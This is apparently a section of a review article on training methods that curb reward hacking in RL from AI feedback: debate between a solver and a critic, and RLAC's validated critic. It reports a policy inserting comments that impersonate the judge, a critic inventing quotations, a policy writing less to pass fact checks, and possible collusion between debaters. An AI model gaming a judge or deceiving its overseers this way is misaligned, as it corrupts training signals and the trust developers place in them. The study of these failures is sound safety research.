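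In the debate runs, the policy plays both sides. As "Alice" it writes a solution, and as "Bob" it criticises that solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. Training on both roles updates the same parameters, using a proprietary reinforcement learning algorithm that the paper does not identify as GRPO. After training, a developer would use only Alice's solutions.

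With direct judging and no critic, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's reward kept rising. Debate reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. This figure depends on a single run with correct answers. If that run had peaked one point higher, the share would be 37%, and one point lower would make it 57%. The stability is the more useful result, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop.

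The researchers tracked hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. For a single prompt, it equals $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, the factor by which a judge's errors scale GRPO's gradient in El Mansouri and colleagues' analysis. The coefficient declined steadily under direct judging but held up much longer under debate. Some of that stability may come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained Alice.

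Under direct judging, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The exploits also raised the judge's reward on held-out problems, so a held-out set scored by the same judge does not protect against them.

### When a critic helps

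A critic helps only if wrong answers are easier to criticise than correct ones. In the earlier three-answer example, the judge accepted 95% of persuasive wrong answers and 90% of correct ones. If the critic cuts acceptance of the persuasive wrong answers to 50% by pointing out real errors, and its groundless complaints cut acceptance of the correct ones to 80%, training favours correct answers. If groundless complaints instead halve both rates, the judge still accepts persuasive wrong answers more often, at 47.5% against 45%.

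In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found a similar condition without training any model. They tested five pairs of debater and judge on programming and logic puzzles. Debate made the judge more accurate in three pairs, mostly because the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. In these three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critique to read. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can measure both conditions before training.

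Bob did not always argue honestly in Kenton and colleagues' runs. He often pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. Telling him to be an "honest broker" did not change what he eventually learned, because he was rewarded for winning. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob wrote at length and won on almost every problem. In GRPO, this would leave Alice with groups of near-identical rewards. The word limit prevented this, but it also stopped Bob from explaining subtle errors.

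The team also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words. Bob then invented quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Letting Alice reply to the critique brought her accuracy almost back to what it was in debate with the normal judge. Her reply made no difference with the normal judge.

Some simpler methods failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than scoring each one separately, so comparison alone does not prevent hacking. Debates with a critic that did not learn did no better than direct judging. When the team used the correct answers to train Bob alone, Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the truth. The judge's ability to use a critique may therefore limit debate more than the critic's ability to write one.

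In a companion post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. Debate adds an opponent that changes with the policy. They note that this works only if both sides try to win, since two models that colluded could fool the judge. The DeepMind runs covered only mathematics, where errors are relatively easy to demonstrate. In a dispute over taste or values, the critic may have no clear error to point to.

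### A critic that has to be right

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, stop the critic from bluffing by checking its claims. (They are not the Wu and colleagues of *TRAC* or the search-agent study.) The critic reads an answer and names one specific thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a date in a biography or an input on which a program will fail. An external validator then checks that one point. If the critic is right, it earns 1 and the policy earns 0. If the answer passes, the rewards are reversed. Writing $R(a,c)$ for the result when the validator checks answer $a$ on point $c$, the two models play

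$$\max_{\text{policy}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(a,c)].$$

The critic reduces the number of facts the validator has to check. If three of a biography's 27 facts are wrong, checking one at random exposes an error 11% of the time. Checking only the critic's pick exposes an error far more often if the critic picks a wrong fact 60% of the time.

Wu and colleagues trained both models with DPO, though they say GRPO would also work. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on eight-sentence biographies, with facts checked against Wikipedia.

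| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Every fact checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC achieved a slightly higher share of correct facts than exhaustive checking, using less than a fifth as many checks. On programming, it raised a Qwen model's average score over several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, while training on a fixed set of tests raised it to 55.9. RLAC ran 192,000 tests, compared with about 7.9 million for the fixed-test method.

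The method depends on the validator's verdicts. When the team replaced them with random ones, a 4-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 0.619 before training to 0.607 after. The critic also has to keep learning. In the programming runs, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42% to 34% in a few rounds, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%.

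The biography runs with a frozen critic are harder to interpret because the policy improved its accuracy partly by writing less. Its share of correct facts was 0.825, slightly higher than the 0.817 it reached with a learning critic, but it gave only 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6. A check for errors alone doesn't penalise omissions, so a policy can satisfy it by saying little.
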